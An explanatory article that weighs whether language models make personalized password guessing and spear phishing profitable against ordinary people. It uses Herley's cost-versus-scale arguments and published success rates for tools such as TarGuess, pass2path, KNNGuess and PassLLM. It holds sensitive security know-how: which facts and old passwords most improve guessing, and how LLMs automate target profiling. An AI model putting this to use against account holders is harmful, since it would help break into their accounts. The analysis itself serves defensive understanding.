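# How Language Models Change the Economics of Personalized Credential Attacks

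## What are personalized credential attacks, and why has cost limited them?

A personalized credential attack uses facts about a person to break into their online account, either by guessing the login or by writing a message that persuades them to hand it over. In everyday security writing, a credential is whatever proves identity at login, and in most of these attacks it is a password. NIST's *Glossary* uses the word more narrowly, for the record that ties an identity to a means of logging in. Until recently, a person had to find the facts and use them, and that time usually cost more than the account was worth. Large language models, the programs behind today's AI assistants, can do much of this work for very little money. Whether that makes it worthwhile to attack ordinary people in large numbers depends mostly on how the cost of each attack compares with its expected return.

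### One account holder, four attacks

Anna Berg, an invented example, is a school nurse with email and bank accounts and a dog called Otto, whose pictures she posts publicly. Some years ago, thieves stole the customer passwords of a shopping site she used.

Password spraying means trying a few very common passwords on many accounts. Anna's address is one of many on the attacker's list, and if none of the passwords opens her account, the attacker moves on to the next. The attacker doesn't need to know anything about the account owners. The method works because enough people choose the same passwords. Herley and Schechter (2019) note in *Distinguishing Attacks from Legitimate Authentication Traffic at Scale* that a list of about a hundred passwords covers about 5 percent of accounts in leaked data.

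In credential stuffing, the attacker takes Anna's username and password from the shopping site's leak and tries the pair, unchanged, on other sites. If she used the same password for her email, the attacker can log in to it. Although the data are hers, a script handles her line like every other line, and the attacker does not care whose account opens. *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits* (Carlini, Nasr and colleagues, 2025) describes the aim as logging in as "someone".

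With targeted guessing the attacker does care who Anna is. The term means guessing at a live login page with facts about the account holder, an old password, or both. Someone would have to look her up, learn about Otto and her birthday, and decide which few guesses those facts make likely. (Usage varies here too. Herley and Schechter call an attack targeted when it concentrates many guesses on a few accounts, with or without personal facts.)

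In phishing, the attacker gets a password without guessing it, by luring a person to a counterfeit site, usually by email, where the person types it in. Generic phishing sends the same message to everyone, so Anna may get a warning from a bank she has never used. Spear phishing uses a deceptive message written for one recipient. Anna's might seem to come from the school's payroll office and mention a colleague by name. A campaign's click rate is the share of recipients who open the link, and its conversion rate is the share of clicks that end in a loss to the victim and income to the attacker. Both spear phishing and targeted guessing depend on open-source intelligence (OSINT), the collection of publicly available information, in this case about a person.

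All the guessing described so far is online, meaning the attacker tries passwords at a live login page and the service limits the number of tries. In offline guessing, the attacker has stolen a service's password file and tests guesses against it on private machines, as fast as the hardware allows. This attacker can test guesses in bulk and so has less need to know about Otto. With only a handful of tries, an online attacker needs each guess to have a better chance of being right, and using personal facts is one way to improve those chances. The economic puzzle therefore concerns online attacks on many people.

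Services can make those attacks harder in several ways. Rate limiting caps failed login attempts per account or per source. It restrains an attacker who concentrates on Anna more than one who tries a few guesses on each of millions of accounts. Multi-factor authentication, or MFA, requires a second proof besides the password, so a correct guess is no longer enough to open the account. A passkey replaces the password with a cryptographic key, kept on a device or synced between devices. The key works only on the genuine site, so an attacker can't use a counterfeit page to get a usable credential from Anna's passkey.

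### The attacker's account

An attacker who wants money has to cover costs, and one line holds the whole account:

profit per target = (chance of success × value of a success) − cost per target − (fixed cost ÷ number of targets)

The chance of success is measured across all targets, including those on whom the attack fails. For phishing, it is the click rate times the conversion rate. For guessing, it is the chance that one of the permitted guesses is right and the account then yields money. The fixed cost is what the attacker pays once, regardless of how many people the attack reaches, for things such as software, servers, a counterfeit site, and a purchased list of addresses.

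These invented figures illustrate the tradeoff between cost and income. Suppose 20% of people who receive a personalized message open its link, and 5% of those clicks end in a $200 loss. One target in a hundred then loses money, and the attacker's expected income is $2 per target. If finding the facts and writing the message takes 15 minutes, and the attacker values their time at $20 an hour, each target costs $5, more than it brings in. The table compares this with a generic message that gets a tenth as many clicks, and with the same personalized message produced by software for 50 cents. The fixed cost is $3,000 in every column.

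| Invented figures | Generic message | Personalized by hand | Personalized by software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Click rate | 2% | 20% | 20% |
| Conversion rate | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Expected income per target | $0.20 | $2.00 | $2.00 |
| Cost per target | almost nothing | $5.00 | $0.50 |
| Left over per target, before fixed cost | $0.20 | −$3.00 | $1.50 |
| Break-even size | 15,000 targets | none | 2,000 targets |

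The last row gives the break-even size, the number of targets at which income covers the fixed cost. Personalizing by hand (the middle column) multiplies the income per target by ten but still has no break-even size, because every further message adds $3 to the loss. Better software or a cheaper server would lower the fixed cost but not the loss per message. The attacker can make this method profitable only by succeeding more often, spending less time on each person, or choosing richer victims. If each success brought $20,000, the expected income would be $200 per target, far more than a quarter of an hour's work costs.

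Carlini and colleagues use a simpler version of the same account, in which an attack's value is the profit per victim times the number of victims, minus the cost of finding a weakness and building the attack. They conclude that an attack with a large upfront cost has to target many victims, and that this scale has ruled out adapting the attack to each one.

A successful attack may also earn less than it seems to, since a stolen password is worth far less than the balance behind it. Herley's *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale* (2014) explains that banks can reverse most transfers once they discover a fraud, so thieves need go-betweens, called money mules, who accept the reversible transfer and send the money on irreversibly. A mule lasts for one or two jobs. Herley argues that the supply of mules, not passwords, limits the trade, and thinks this explains reports that stolen credentials sell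 for fractions of a penny on the dollar. He considers most passwords for other kinds of account worthless to a thief.

### Why effort per person loses to scale

Cormac Herley of Microsoft Research argues in *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale* (2010) that personalized attacks do not pay against most people. He sorts attacks by how their cost changes when the number of targets doubles. In a scalable attack, the cost hardly changes. For example, an attacker with the equipment in place pays about the same to send ten million phishing emails as five million, according to Threatpost's *The Economics of Targeted Attacks*, a news report on Herley's talk. In a non-scalable attack, the cost also doubles, because each target takes work.

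Herley's example is a real spam campaign. Researchers who had taken over a small part of a criminal network found that 350 million emails sent over 26 days produced 28 sales worth just over $2,700, according to CircleID (2008). Herley rounds the income to $2,800 and assumes that the spammer broke even, so the campaign also cost $2,800. He then gives the same budget to an attacker who spends one hour per person at the minimum wage. That attacker reaches 386 people, and the spammer reaches about 900,000 times as many.

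An attack's income is the number of people reached, times the share who succumb (the yield), times the value of each. To match the spammer, the attacker who works by hand has to make up the missing reach with the other two:

(her yield ÷ his yield) × (her value per victim ÷ his value per victim) ≥ his reach ÷ her reach

If a mass attacker reaches 10,000 times as many people as a targeted attacker, and the targeted attacker takes 1,000 times as much from each victim, the targeted attacker must turn more than ten times as large a share of the people reached into victims to take in more money.

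The targeted attacker may still be able to compete despite the inequality. At the same value per victim, she would need 28 successes among her 386 people, or about 7 percent, which is conceivable because the spammer sold to only one recipient in 12.5 million. Herley acknowledges that yields this low leave her an opening, but he advises against competing on yield alone. He cites an experiment by Jagatic and colleagues in which generic phishing succeeded on 16 percent of recipients and targeted phishing on 72 percent. That 4.5-fold improvement is little help to an attacker whose reach is 100,000 times smaller. The comparison is rough, though. Generic phishing in the experiment succeeded far more often than the spam campaign, where success also meant a purchase, so 4.5 may understate how much targeting gains over the bulk mail that criminals really send.

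Personalized attacks also become less profitable over time. Mass attackers flood the market with stolen passwords and hijacked computers, which lowers the price of both. They can make up for this by attacking more people at almost no extra cost, but an attacker who personalizes her attacks still spends an hour on each person, and that hour costs as much as before.

The spammer gains from personalizing his own messages only if the extra work on each one costs less than the extra income it brings. Using the 4.5-fold improvement and the spam campaign's income, Herley puts the limit on that cost at $0.00002 per message, or two thousandths of a cent, and concludes that a scalable attack has to be automated from end to end. The exact limit is specific to that campaign, which earned less than a thousandth of a cent per email. An attack that earned more per message could spend proportionally more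 on personalizing each one.

That leaves the attacker who works by hand with richer victims. She needs wealth to be concentrated in a few people, and she needs to be able to tell from outside who they are. *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale* confirms the concentration, reporting that fewer than 2 percent of Americans have above-average wealth. But this also means she should ignore nearly everybody else, including Anna Berg, because time spent on them lowers her average return. Herley gives this as one reason so many people with careless security habits come to no harm.

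Florêncio and Herley (2011) observe in *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* that a dog's name may open an occasional bank account, but learning the names of a million users' dogs costs far more than the names are worth. As a hypothetical example, if finding each name took five minutes of labor at $20 an hour, a million names would cost about $1.7 million. If one name in a thousand opened an account worth $100, the attacker would collect $100,000. A strategy that looks easy against one person, in their words, "leads to bankruptcy in expectation". They contrast this with the usual rule that security is only as strong as its weakest link, which fits an attacker determined to get into one particular account. An attacker who targets a whole population at once faces the combined effort of all its members and needs to make a profit on average across them.

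Herley's later paper gives reasons to doubt that an attacker could look up only the people whose dogs' names are worth having. Suppose one person in 10,000 would be profitable, and the attacker can afford to fail 19 times for each success. She then needs a visible sign that is about 500 times as common among profitable people as among the rest. Such signs are hard to find, and she can learn what distinguishes profitable people only after finding many of them. Herley assumes that looking people up takes little work compared with attacking them. Where looking them up is most of the work, as with the dogs' names, her position is worse.

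### The two costs that language models might lower

Herley's argument depends on the price of a person's time, and he made it when no machine could read Anna's public posts and make sense of them. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2018) described the same trade-off between an attack's scale and its effectiveness, and forecast that AI would ease it. Its example was spear phishing, which required skilled people to pick valuable targets, research their social and professional circles, and write messages that were plausible in that setting. Carlini and colleagues expect that language models could let one attacker reach many people and tailor the attack to each, which has almost never been possible. *Attack Once, Compromise All?* (Hetzel, Nemes and Müller-Quade, 2026), a paper about voting systems, remarks in passing that Herley's conclusion about personalized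 phishing might no longer hold because of AI, but offers no calculation.

An attacker's cost per target has two main parts. The first is the cost of finding facts about the person, which both targeted guessing and spear phishing require. The attacker has to identify the right Anna Berg among several and find out where she works, who her colleagues are and what her dog is called.

The other cost is turning those facts into something usable. A guesser must decide which few passwords to try within the permitted number of attempts, and a phisher must write a message that Anna would believe. In *Engineered Persuasion*, Francia, Hansen and colleagues (2026) asked 180 working Americans to judge simulated phishing emails that a language model had written from details of their own jobs. Details that fitted a person's role and routine made a message more credible, while wrong or vague ones aroused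 suspicion. An attacker who spends less on gathering facts may therefore get fewer clicks. In *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*, Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2024) addressed both costs with a tool that gathers the information, profiles each target and sends the email.

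## How often does targeted password guessing succeed?

An attacker who knows one of Anna Berg's old passwords has a fair chance of guessing a different one. In tests on leaked data, a method published in 2026 guessed about one password in four within 100 tries for ordinary users, and one in ten for a group made up mostly of people who run websites. An older method guessed 6 percent when tested on accounts in use at an American university. There is less evidence on attackers who know only personal facts, and it is older, but it suggests that such facts help less than an old password. All these rates measure only the chance of a correct guess, which is one part of the attacker's chance of success.

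### Why facts and old passwords help

The best first guess for an attacker who knows nothing about Anna is the most popular password. Only 0.9 percent of users had that password in the 1.4 billion leaked email and password pairs that Pal, Daniel and colleagues studied in *Beyond Credential Stuffing* (2019). An attacker who knows facts about Anna, or a password she has used before, can start with likelier guesses.

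Targeted guesses are more likely to succeed because people have too many accounts to remember an unrelated password for each. Li and Wang cite estimates of 80 to 107 accounts for the average user in *Targeted Password Guessing Using k-Nearest Neighbors* (2026). To cope, people build passwords from names, dates and other things they won't forget, and reuse them on other sites, sometimes with a small change.

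*A Study of Personal Information in Human-chosen Passwords and Its Security Implications* (Li, Wang and Sun, 2016) measured how often personal facts appear in passwords, using account data that leaked from China's official railway ticket site at the end of 2014. Passengers had to register with a real name and ID number, so the data included reliable personal facts alongside each password. Of 131,389 passwords, 60.1 percent contained at least one such fact. A birthdate appeared in 24.1 percent, the account name in 23.6 percent, the user's name in 22.4 percent and part of the email address in 12.7 percent. ID and phone numbers appeared in about 3 percent each.

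The 60.1 percent figure overstates how many passwords an attacker could guess from personal facts. The researchers counted any run of three characters that a password shared with an email address, account name, phone number or ID number, and some of those matches must be coincidences. A password that contains a birthdate often contains something else that the attacker would also have to guess. The five most common patterns made up entirely of personal facts cover at most 17 percent of the passwords. Men also held 92 percent of the accounts, and in samples of equal size they used personal facts more often than women (61.0 percent against 54.1).

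Earlier studies collected by Li and Wang found that 20 to 59 percent of users reuse a password exactly and 21 to 33 percent alter one slightly. Pal and colleagues found that about 40 percent of password pairs that seemed to belong to the same person were identical. Of the pairs that differed, 82 percent were four or more edits apart, and only 9 percent were one edit apart. An edit is one character added, removed or replaced. When the old password fails, an attacker is therefore often trying to guess one that is very different.

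Some of the spread in these estimates comes from the data. Pal and colleagues used a compilation with repeated entries removed, so someone who used the same password everywhere under one email address appears only once. Li and Wang found that only 5 percent of the password pairs in that compilation matched exactly, against 34 percent in a later and larger one. Password rules also affect reuse. Security Magazine describes a comparison of leaked passwords with the official rules of 22 American universities. It found that reuse might reach 40 percent where the rules were loose. At the researchers' own university, which required at least 15 characters, almost nobody reused a password. The comparison can identify leaked passwords that a university would have accepted, but not whether anyone there used them.

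### How researchers run the tests

Researchers can't try guesses on strangers' accounts, so they simulate attacks with passwords that thieves have already published. They find an email address that appears in two leaks, assume that one person chose both passwords, treat one as known to the attacker, and hide the other. A program trained on millions of similar pairs then ranks guesses for the hidden password, and the attack succeeds if the correct guess is near enough to the top. Pal and colleagues tested 100,000 randomly chosen people this way. Li and Wang ran 13 such attacks on 12 leaks containing 4.8 billion passwords in total.

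Studies usually count an attack as successful if it finds the password within 100 guesses. Lancaster University (2016), announcing one of these studies, explained that NIST, the American standards agency, advised services to limit each account to 100 attempts in 30 days. A much lower limit would lock out owners who mistype or forget their passwords, and would let anyone lock a stranger's account by entering wrong passwords on purpose. Sites set their own limits, and some allow far more.

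Most successes come early, so the exact number of guesses matters less than one might expect. Li and Wang's program found 19.72 percent of common users' passwords in 10 guesses, 25.40 percent in 100 and 30.62 percent in 1,000. These figures exclude people who had reused a password exactly. More than three quarters of the passwords it found in 100 guesses came in the first 10.

Researchers classify users as "common" or "security-savvy" by the website they used. Li and Wang's security-savvy users come mainly from 000Webhost, a web-hosting company. Most of its customers were site administrators, who the researchers reason were likely to take more care, but nobody tested what they knew about security. Five of the seven attacks behind the common-user rate used Chinese leaks, while all three behind the security-savvy rate used English ones. 000Webhost also required at least one letter and one digit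 in every password. Language and site rules, as well as caution, may therefore explain part of the gap between the groups.

The most important thing to check in any published success rate is whether it includes exact reuse. If Anna's hidden password is the same as her known one, the first guess finds it, but ordinary credential stuffing would have found it too. Pal and colleagues therefore report results both with and without exact reuse. The results with it describe a site that takes no precautions against stuffing. The results without it describe a site that makes people replace any password found in a leak, and only these isolate what targeted guessing adds to stuffing.

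### What each kind of knowledge is worth

*Targeted online password guessing* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) introduced TarGuess, a set of models for attackers with different kinds of information. Within 100 guesses, TarGuess-I, the version for an attacker who has only personal facts, did 46 percent better than the best earlier method against "normal" users and 142 percent better against security-savvy users. These gains are relative, so the success rates could still be low. For example, a 142 percent improvement would raise a success rate of 2 percent to just under 5 percent.

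Pal and colleagues built pass2path, a program that guesses a person's password from an old one alone, and trained it on 144 million password pairs to predict how people change their passwords. Excluding exact reuse, it found 13.1 percent of the hidden passwords in 100 guesses and 15.8 percent in 1,000 (the abstract gives more than 16 percent). Trying only the most popular passwords would have found 2.5 and 5.2 percent. With exact reuse included, pass2path found 48.3 percent in 1,000 guesses, and about 40 percentage points of that came from the first guess. For people with at least two known passwords, the rate without exact reuse rose to 23 percent.

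The advantage of targeting shrinks as the number of guesses grows. Pass2path guessed six times as many passwords as the list of popular passwords did in 10 guesses, five times as many in 100 and three times as many in 1,000. Pal and colleagues expect the list to overtake Pass2path at around 100,000 guesses, which normally only offline guessing reaches.

KNNGuess, Li and Wang's program, searches a large store of leaked password pairs for people whose passwords resemble the target's old one and bases its guesses on what those people did. Within 100 guesses it found 25.40 percent of common users' passwords and 10.26 percent of security-savvy users', excluding exact reuse. Including exact reuse raises the rates to 47.10 and 26.61 percent. Across the seven common-user attacks, the known and hidden passwords were identical in about 29 percent of pairs on average. Even in this favorable test, plain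 credential stuffing, which tries the old password unchanged, would therefore open about 29 accounts in 100, and the next 99 guesses would open about 18 more.

Some of the remaining successes had little to do with the old password. Li and Wang sorted 35,000 passwords that KNNGuess had found, and 80 percent were simple or moderate alterations of the old password. Another 18 percent were popular passwords, which an attacker might have tried on anybody. Fewer than 2 percent had the looser connection in meaning that KNNGuess was designed to catch.

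Progress has also been slow. When Li and Wang reran older programs on their own data, TarGuess-II, a 2016 program that uses only an old password, found 20.92 percent of common users' passwords in 100 guesses. *Pass2Edit*, from 2023, reached 23.46 percent on the same test, and KNNGuess added about two percentage points to that in 2026. Published rates can make progress look faster. Xiu and Wang's *PointerGuess* (2024) reported 48.30 percent for common users and 28.42 percent for security-savvy ones, but in Li and Wang's test, which excluded exact reuse, the same program found 22.12 and 8.58 percent. The most likely reason is that the higher rates include exact reuse.

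Published success rates are highest for attackers who have both an old password and personal facts about the target. TarGuess-III and TarGuess-IV, which model such attackers, guessed over 73 percent of normal users' passwords and over 32 percent of security-savvy users' within 100 guesses. These rates almost certainly include exact password reuse, since they far exceed what programs achieve without it, but the abstract doesn't specify this. More recently, *Password Guessing Using Large Language Models* (Zou, An and Wang) reported that a language model with the same information beat earlier methods by 13 to 36 percent.

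| What the attacker knows | Study and data | Users | Guesses | Success without exact reuse | Success with exact reuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Popular passwords only | Pal and colleagues, leaks up to 2017 | General | 100 | 2.5% | 1.9% |
| Personal facts | Wang and colleagues (TarGuess-I), ten Chinese and English leaks | Normal | 100 | 46% better than the best earlier method | Does not apply |
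| Personal facts | Same | Security-savvy | 100 | 142% better than the best earlier method | Does not apply |
| An old password | Pal and colleagues, leaks up to 2017 | General | 100 | 13.1% | 46.7% |
| An old password | Same | General | 1,000 | 15.8% | 48.3% |
| An old password | Li and Wang (KNNGuess), leaks from 2011 to 2021 | Common | 100 | 25.40% | 47.10% |
| An old password | Same | Security-savvy | 100 | 10.26% | 26.61% |
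| An old password and personal facts | Wang and colleagues (TarGuess-III and IV), ten Chinese and English leaks | Normal | 100 | Not given | Over 73% (probably) |
| An old password and personal facts | Same | Security-savvy | 100 | Not given | Over 32% (probably) |

Subtracting 47 from 73 does not give the value of personal facts, because the two rates come from different people. Wang and colleagues used data leaked from the Chinese railway site. According to Li and colleagues, the thieves reportedly collected that data by trying usernames and passwords from other leaks. If so, everyone in it had reused a password at least once, and an attacker with an old password will do unusually well against them.

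An old password usually helps a guesser more than personal facts do. Pal and colleagues drew that conclusion from earlier work, including TarGuess, and trained their own program on passwords alone. The rates of password reuse and of personal facts in passwords also support it. In most of these data sets, an old password opens between a sixth and two fifths of accounts on the first try. An attacker with only personal facts still has to work out which ones the person used, how they fit together and what else is in the password. If none of a person's passwords have leaked, though, personal facts may be all the attacker has.

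Old passwords also take much less work to use. They come in files of millions, already attached to email addresses, so attackers don't have to look anyone up. Pal and colleagues needed about four hours of computing to prepare up to 1,000 guesses for each of 100,000 people. KNNGuess is slower, taking roughly a second per person to generate 1,000 guesses on a workstation with a single graphics card. In Herley's terms, this kind of guessing is already scalable.

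### From leaked files to accounts in use

Pal and colleagues also tested their program on real accounts, with the help of Cornell University's IT security office. They found about 15,700 active Cornell accounts whose owners' email addresses appeared in the leaks. Cornell required passwords of at least eight characters drawn from at least three of four types (capitals, lowercase letters, digits and symbols). The researchers retrained the program on passwords that met this rule.

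The program found the passwords of 3.3 percent of these accounts in 10 guesses, 6.0 percent in 100 and 8.4 percent in 1,000. On leaked data, the rates were 9.9, 13.1 and 15.8 percent. Its success rate on Cornell's accounts was thus a third of its rate on leaked data at 10 guesses, the count that matters most for an online attack, and slightly more than half at 1,000. Only 22 accounts still used the leaked password, because Cornell used an outside service to guard against credential stuffing. Trying only popular passwords opened 0.1 percent of accounts in 1,000 guesses.

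Pal and colleagues could not fully explain the shortfall. They suspect that people at Cornell choose passwords differently from the people in the leaks, and that programs trained on leaked data slightly overfit it. They also point out that a test made entirely of leaked passwords may favor weak ones. The result still matters for the economics of the attack, because the program guessed 1,316 passwords at a university that had already dealt with exact reuse.

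In a second comparison with real accounts, *A Two-Decade Retrospective Analysis of a University's Vulnerability to Attacks*, Nisenoff, Golla and colleagues (2023) searched hundreds of breaches and a dozen large compilations for University of Chicago usernames. They guessed the passwords of 32.0 percent of the accounts whose university email address appeared in a breach. That is nearly four times Cornell's rate, but the two rates measure different things because the Chicago researchers looked back over twenty years and counted exact reuse. In a talk, *Measuring the Risk Password Reuse Poses for a University* (PasswordsCon, 2025), the researchers added that many of the reused passwords had stayed active for years. They also reported that attackers were almost four times as likely to have exploited a password that appeared unchanged in a breach.

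The Chicago study also suggests that guessing succeeds less often when it is unclear whom an old password belongs to. When only the username matched, and the email address might have been someone else's, the researchers guessed just 6.5 percent of the passwords. Several strangers could easily share a common username. Most tests on leaked data avoid the problem by pairing passwords only when the full email address is the same.

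The age of the leaks is another reason for caution. Four of the five Chinese leaks in Li and Wang's collection date from December 2011, and the newest leak in the collection dates from February 2021. We can't tell from a leak's date when each person chose their password, and habits may have changed since. But some people keep using old passwords. Li and Wang matched people in a 2012 leak from LinkedIn with the same people in a 2020 leak from MathWay, an education site, and the two passwords were identical in 32 percent of cases.

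Results from Chinese data may not carry over to Anna either. Li and colleagues note that Chinese users rely more heavily on digits than English speakers do, perhaps because Chinese characters are hard to use in a password. KNNGuess's lead over Pass2Edit was also nearly twice as large on Chinese data as on the whole collection. A birthdate may well be a better clue to a Chinese user's password than to that of a Norwegian school nurse, but these studies don't measure that.

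These success rates apply only to people whose passwords have leaked, and an attacker with a list of names won't have an old password for everyone on it. In a hypothetical list where half the people have never had a password leaked, a 6 percent rate becomes 3 percent across the whole list. The tests on leaked data also count every correct guess as a success and don't include MFA or checks for logins from an unfamiliar device or country.

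The tests favor the attacker most by supplying personal facts. The railway site's file listed each passenger's name, birthdate, email address, phone number and ID number, already matched to the right password. A real attacker would have to buy such a file or collect the facts one person at a time, and would sometimes collect them about the wrong person. The file also doesn't include the kind of thing Anna posts about. Li and colleagues expected to find more personal facts in passwords if they knew more about people, and a pet's name is an obvious candidate, but they had no way to check.

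## Do language models guess passwords better than earlier methods?

Language models guess passwords somewhat better than earlier programs after training on leaked passwords. In a 2025 test that supplied personal facts but no old password, the trained models guessed the passwords of about 2 to 10 more people per hundred than earlier programs did. General chat models did very badly in another 2025 test, but it used tiny models and invented people, so it is weak evidence about the strongest models. An old password, if the attacker can get one, usually helps more than a better model.

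### Chat models without special training

A general chat model has learned from ordinary text how people name their pets, write dates and talk about football teams. If that were enough to guess passwords, an attacker could use an existing model instead of a specialized program.

*When Intelligence Fails* (Rehman, Shah and colleagues, 2025) tested three freely available models on 20,000 fictitious people. Each model was given a person's name, username, birthdate, location, hobbies, favorite word and email address, and made ten guesses at the password. TinyLlama found 1.34 percent of the passwords, Falcon-RW-1B 0.64 percent and Flan-T5-Small 0.57 percent. Flan-T5-Small did no better with ten guesses than with one. Five older techniques, which use fixed rules or statistics about common patterns, found between 17.0 and 31.1 percent.

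Even 1.34 percent overstates how well the models would do against a login page, which checks capitals and punctuation. The researchers ignored both when they compared guesses with passwords. When they required an exact match, none of the three models found any passwords.

Rehman and colleagues conclude that current language models can't replace older tools without further training for the task, but their evidence is too narrow to support this because the models they tested were small. TinyLlama has 1.1 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), Falcon-RW-1B has about as many, and Flan-T5-Small has far fewer. Frontier models, the strongest ones from the leading companies, are much larger and much better at following instructions. The small models may have failed partly because they could not reliably produce ten sensible guesses at all.

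Another weakness is that the people are invented. Nobody chose these passwords, and the paper doesn't explain where they came from. If a program built them from the profiles by a fixed recipe, the older techniques had an advantage they would lose against real people. The scores are some evidence of this. One older technique tries runs of neighboring keys on the keyboard, which have nothing to do with the account holder, and it found 17 percent of the passwords in ten guesses. On real leaked data, Pal and colleagues' list of popular passwords found 2.5 percent in a hundred guesses. Ignoring capitals and punctuation may explain some of that gap, but the invented passwords are probably also far more alike than real ones.

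The paper is also inconsistent. It gives the rule-based technique's score as 21.9 percent in the results and 33.07 percent in the discussion, and in the conclusion it names Flan-T5-Small as the best model, although TinyLlama found more than twice as many passwords.

*Password Strength Analysis Through Social Network Data Exposure* (2025) tested how well larger commercial models, including ChatGPT 3.5, Claude 2.1 and Gemini 1.0, could judge a password's strength given what its owner had revealed online. Claude 2.1 did best, with an accuracy of 77 percent when it had plenty of personal data. The paper warns that attackers could use such models to guess passwords, but guessing is much harder than judging, because the model has to produce the whole password without seeing it rather than notice, for example, that it contains the name Otto.

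Zou and colleagues expect even a stronger general model, ChatGPT-4o, to guess passwords poorly, because its training data are fixed and not adapted to specialized work. That expectation is reasonable but untested, so how well a frontier model would guess without special training remains an open question.

### Models trained on leaked passwords

In May 2025, Carlini and colleagues predicted that a language model trained on passwords and facts about their owners could learn which passwords a particular person is most likely to use. That August, Zou and colleagues presented PassLLM, a system of this kind, and tested it on 11 sets of leaked passwords. It guessed 12.54 to 31.63 percent of common users' passwords within 100 tries using only personal facts. Zou and colleagues report that this is 15.10 to 45.98 percent better than the best earlier method.

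That last figure, 46 percent, is a relative gain, meaning the improvement divided by the earlier method's success rate. It cannot mean 46 more passwords in every hundred, because PassLLM never guessed more than 32 in a hundred. If the earlier method guesses 20 passwords in a hundred, a relative gain of 30 percent brings the number to 26, an absolute gain of 6 percentage points.

The abstract doesn't match each gain with a success rate, but the ends of the two ranges set limits on the absolute gain.

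| PassLLM's success rate | Relative gain | Implied rate of the earlier method | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12.54% | 15.10% | 10.9% | 1.6 |
| 12.54% | 45.98% | 8.6% | 3.9 |
| 31.63% | 15.10% | 27.5% | 4.1 |
| 31.63% | 45.98% | 21.7% | 10.0 |

An attacker with personal facts about 10,000 people would therefore guess about 160 to 1,000 more passwords with PassLLM than with the earlier program.

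The absolute gain shows how many more passwords the attacker guesses, while the relative gain shows how much income from the same list of people grows, provided that each correct guess is worth the same on average. An increase of 15 to 46 percent is useful, but it is much smaller than the gap in reach between Herley's spammer and his attacker who works by hand. Better guessing could close that gap only if the cost per person also fell steeply.

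PassLLM's advantage depends on what the attacker knows. Zou and colleagues report these gains over the best earlier method in each case:

| What the attacker knows | PassLLM's relative gain |
|---|---|
| Nothing about the person | 2.87% to 17.07% |
| An old password | 6.31% to 13.87% |
| Personal facts | 15.10% to 45.98% |
| An old password and personal facts | 13.44% to 36.14% |

The gains are largest when guesses draw on personal facts. A plausible reason is that a model trained on ordinary text already handles names, dates and words well. The gains from knowing an old password may be smaller because people often alter old passwords in mechanical ways that earlier programs had already learned. If PassLLM's gain with an old password carried over to Li and Wang's test, it would raise Pass2Edit's success rate there by 1.5 to 3.3 percentage points.

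Language models also need more computing power than the programs they replace. Zou and colleagues identify this as a problem and report a version for untargeted guessing that runs 11.5 times faster and is almost as successful.

### Progress without a large language model

A better success rate doesn't require a large language model. KNNGuess, which Li and Wang published six months after PassLLM, is a smaller program made only for passwords. It did 18.09 percent better on average than Pass2Edit and PointerGuess, the two strongest earlier programs in their comparison. They didn't compare it with PassLLM, so their results don't show which is better at guessing a password from an old one.

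In their figures, KNNGuess's relative lead over PointerGuess in 100 tries was 15 percent against common users and 20 percent against security-savvy ones. In absolute terms, its lead was smaller against security-savvy users, at 1.7 percentage points compared with 3.3 against common users.

KNNGuess does contain a Transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, but using a language model's design evidently doesn't guarantee good guesses. Li and Wang call the Transformer's results on its own unsatisfactory, and adding a search through similar passwords raised its success rate by a third on average. The weakest of the five older programs they tested was PassBERT, whose design comes from BERT, an early language model from Google. KNNGuess guessed more than twice as many passwords as PassBERT in 1,000 tries.

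A new program's lead over its rivals can also depend partly on which test is used. With exact reuse excluded, *Pass2Edit* reported a success rate of 24.2 percent for common users, and Xiu and Wang reported 25.21 percent for PointerGuess, but both programs scored lower when Li and Wang reran them. Li and Wang kept the settings from the original papers, which may have suited the original data better.

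The largest recent gain comes from a program that combines old passwords, personal facts and general lists of leaked passwords. In *MDIGuess*, Tang, Peng and colleagues (2026) criticize earlier methods for using each kind of information separately. Across eight simulated attacks, their program guessed 35.14 percent of passwords within 1,000 tries, on average 43.64 percent more than four earlier programs. The earlier programs must have averaged roughly 24 or 25 percent, so the lead is about 10 percentage points. In the cases they examined, adding a list of popular passwords and preliminary training on general leaks improved the result by only 0.87 to 1.39 percent, so most of the lead probably comes from elsewhere, perhaps from combining what is known about each person.

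### Untargeted guessing and the stolen password file

*PassGPT+* (Anand, Lakshmanan and Yari, 2026) tests whether knowledge of ordinary language helps a model guess passwords. The paper's program starts from GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, while its predecessor, PassGPT, learned from passwords alone. Neither uses facts about the account holder. The paper compares both with Hashcat, a standard tool that applies handwritten rules, on passwords of up to ten characters stolen in 2009 from RockYou, a maker of social network apps.

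| Number of guesses | Hashcat | PassGPT | PassGPT+ | Relative gain over PassGPT | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 0.092% | 0.050% | 0.085% | 70% | 0.035 |
| 1 million | 0.69% | 0.50% | 0.78% | 56% | 0.28 |
| 10 million | 4.65% | 4.25% | 5.66% | 33% | 1.4 |
| 100 million | Not given | 19.37% | 22.53% | 16% | 3.2 |

As the number of guesses grows, the relative gain shrinks but the absolute gain rises. PassGPT+ beats Hashcat only at a million guesses or more, which is more than anyone could make at a login page. At the limit NIST advised, 100 tries every 30 days, 100 million guesses against one account would take about 82,000 years. The improvement therefore matters for offline guessing.

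These percentages are not the chances of opening an account, because Anand and colleagues removed from the test every password that also appeared in the training data, which eliminated the most popular ones, and counted each remaining password once. An online attacker who tries popular passwords succeeds much more often in a hundred guesses than the first row of the table suggests.

The source of the gain is also uncertain. PassGPT+ differs from PassGPT in its knowledge of ordinary text, but it is also a larger network and went through its training data three times instead of once. Anand and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't test these changes separately. They do show that PassGPT+ also works beyond the RockYou leak. Without further training, it found 17.72 percent of the passwords in a 2020 collection in 100 million guesses, about four fifths of its rate on the RockYou data.

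### A better model or an old password?

In most of Li and Wang's tests, trying each user's old password unchanged opened roughly a sixth to a third of accounts in one guess, without a model. PassLLM's success rate after 100 guesses was at most 10 percentage points higher than that of the best earlier program.

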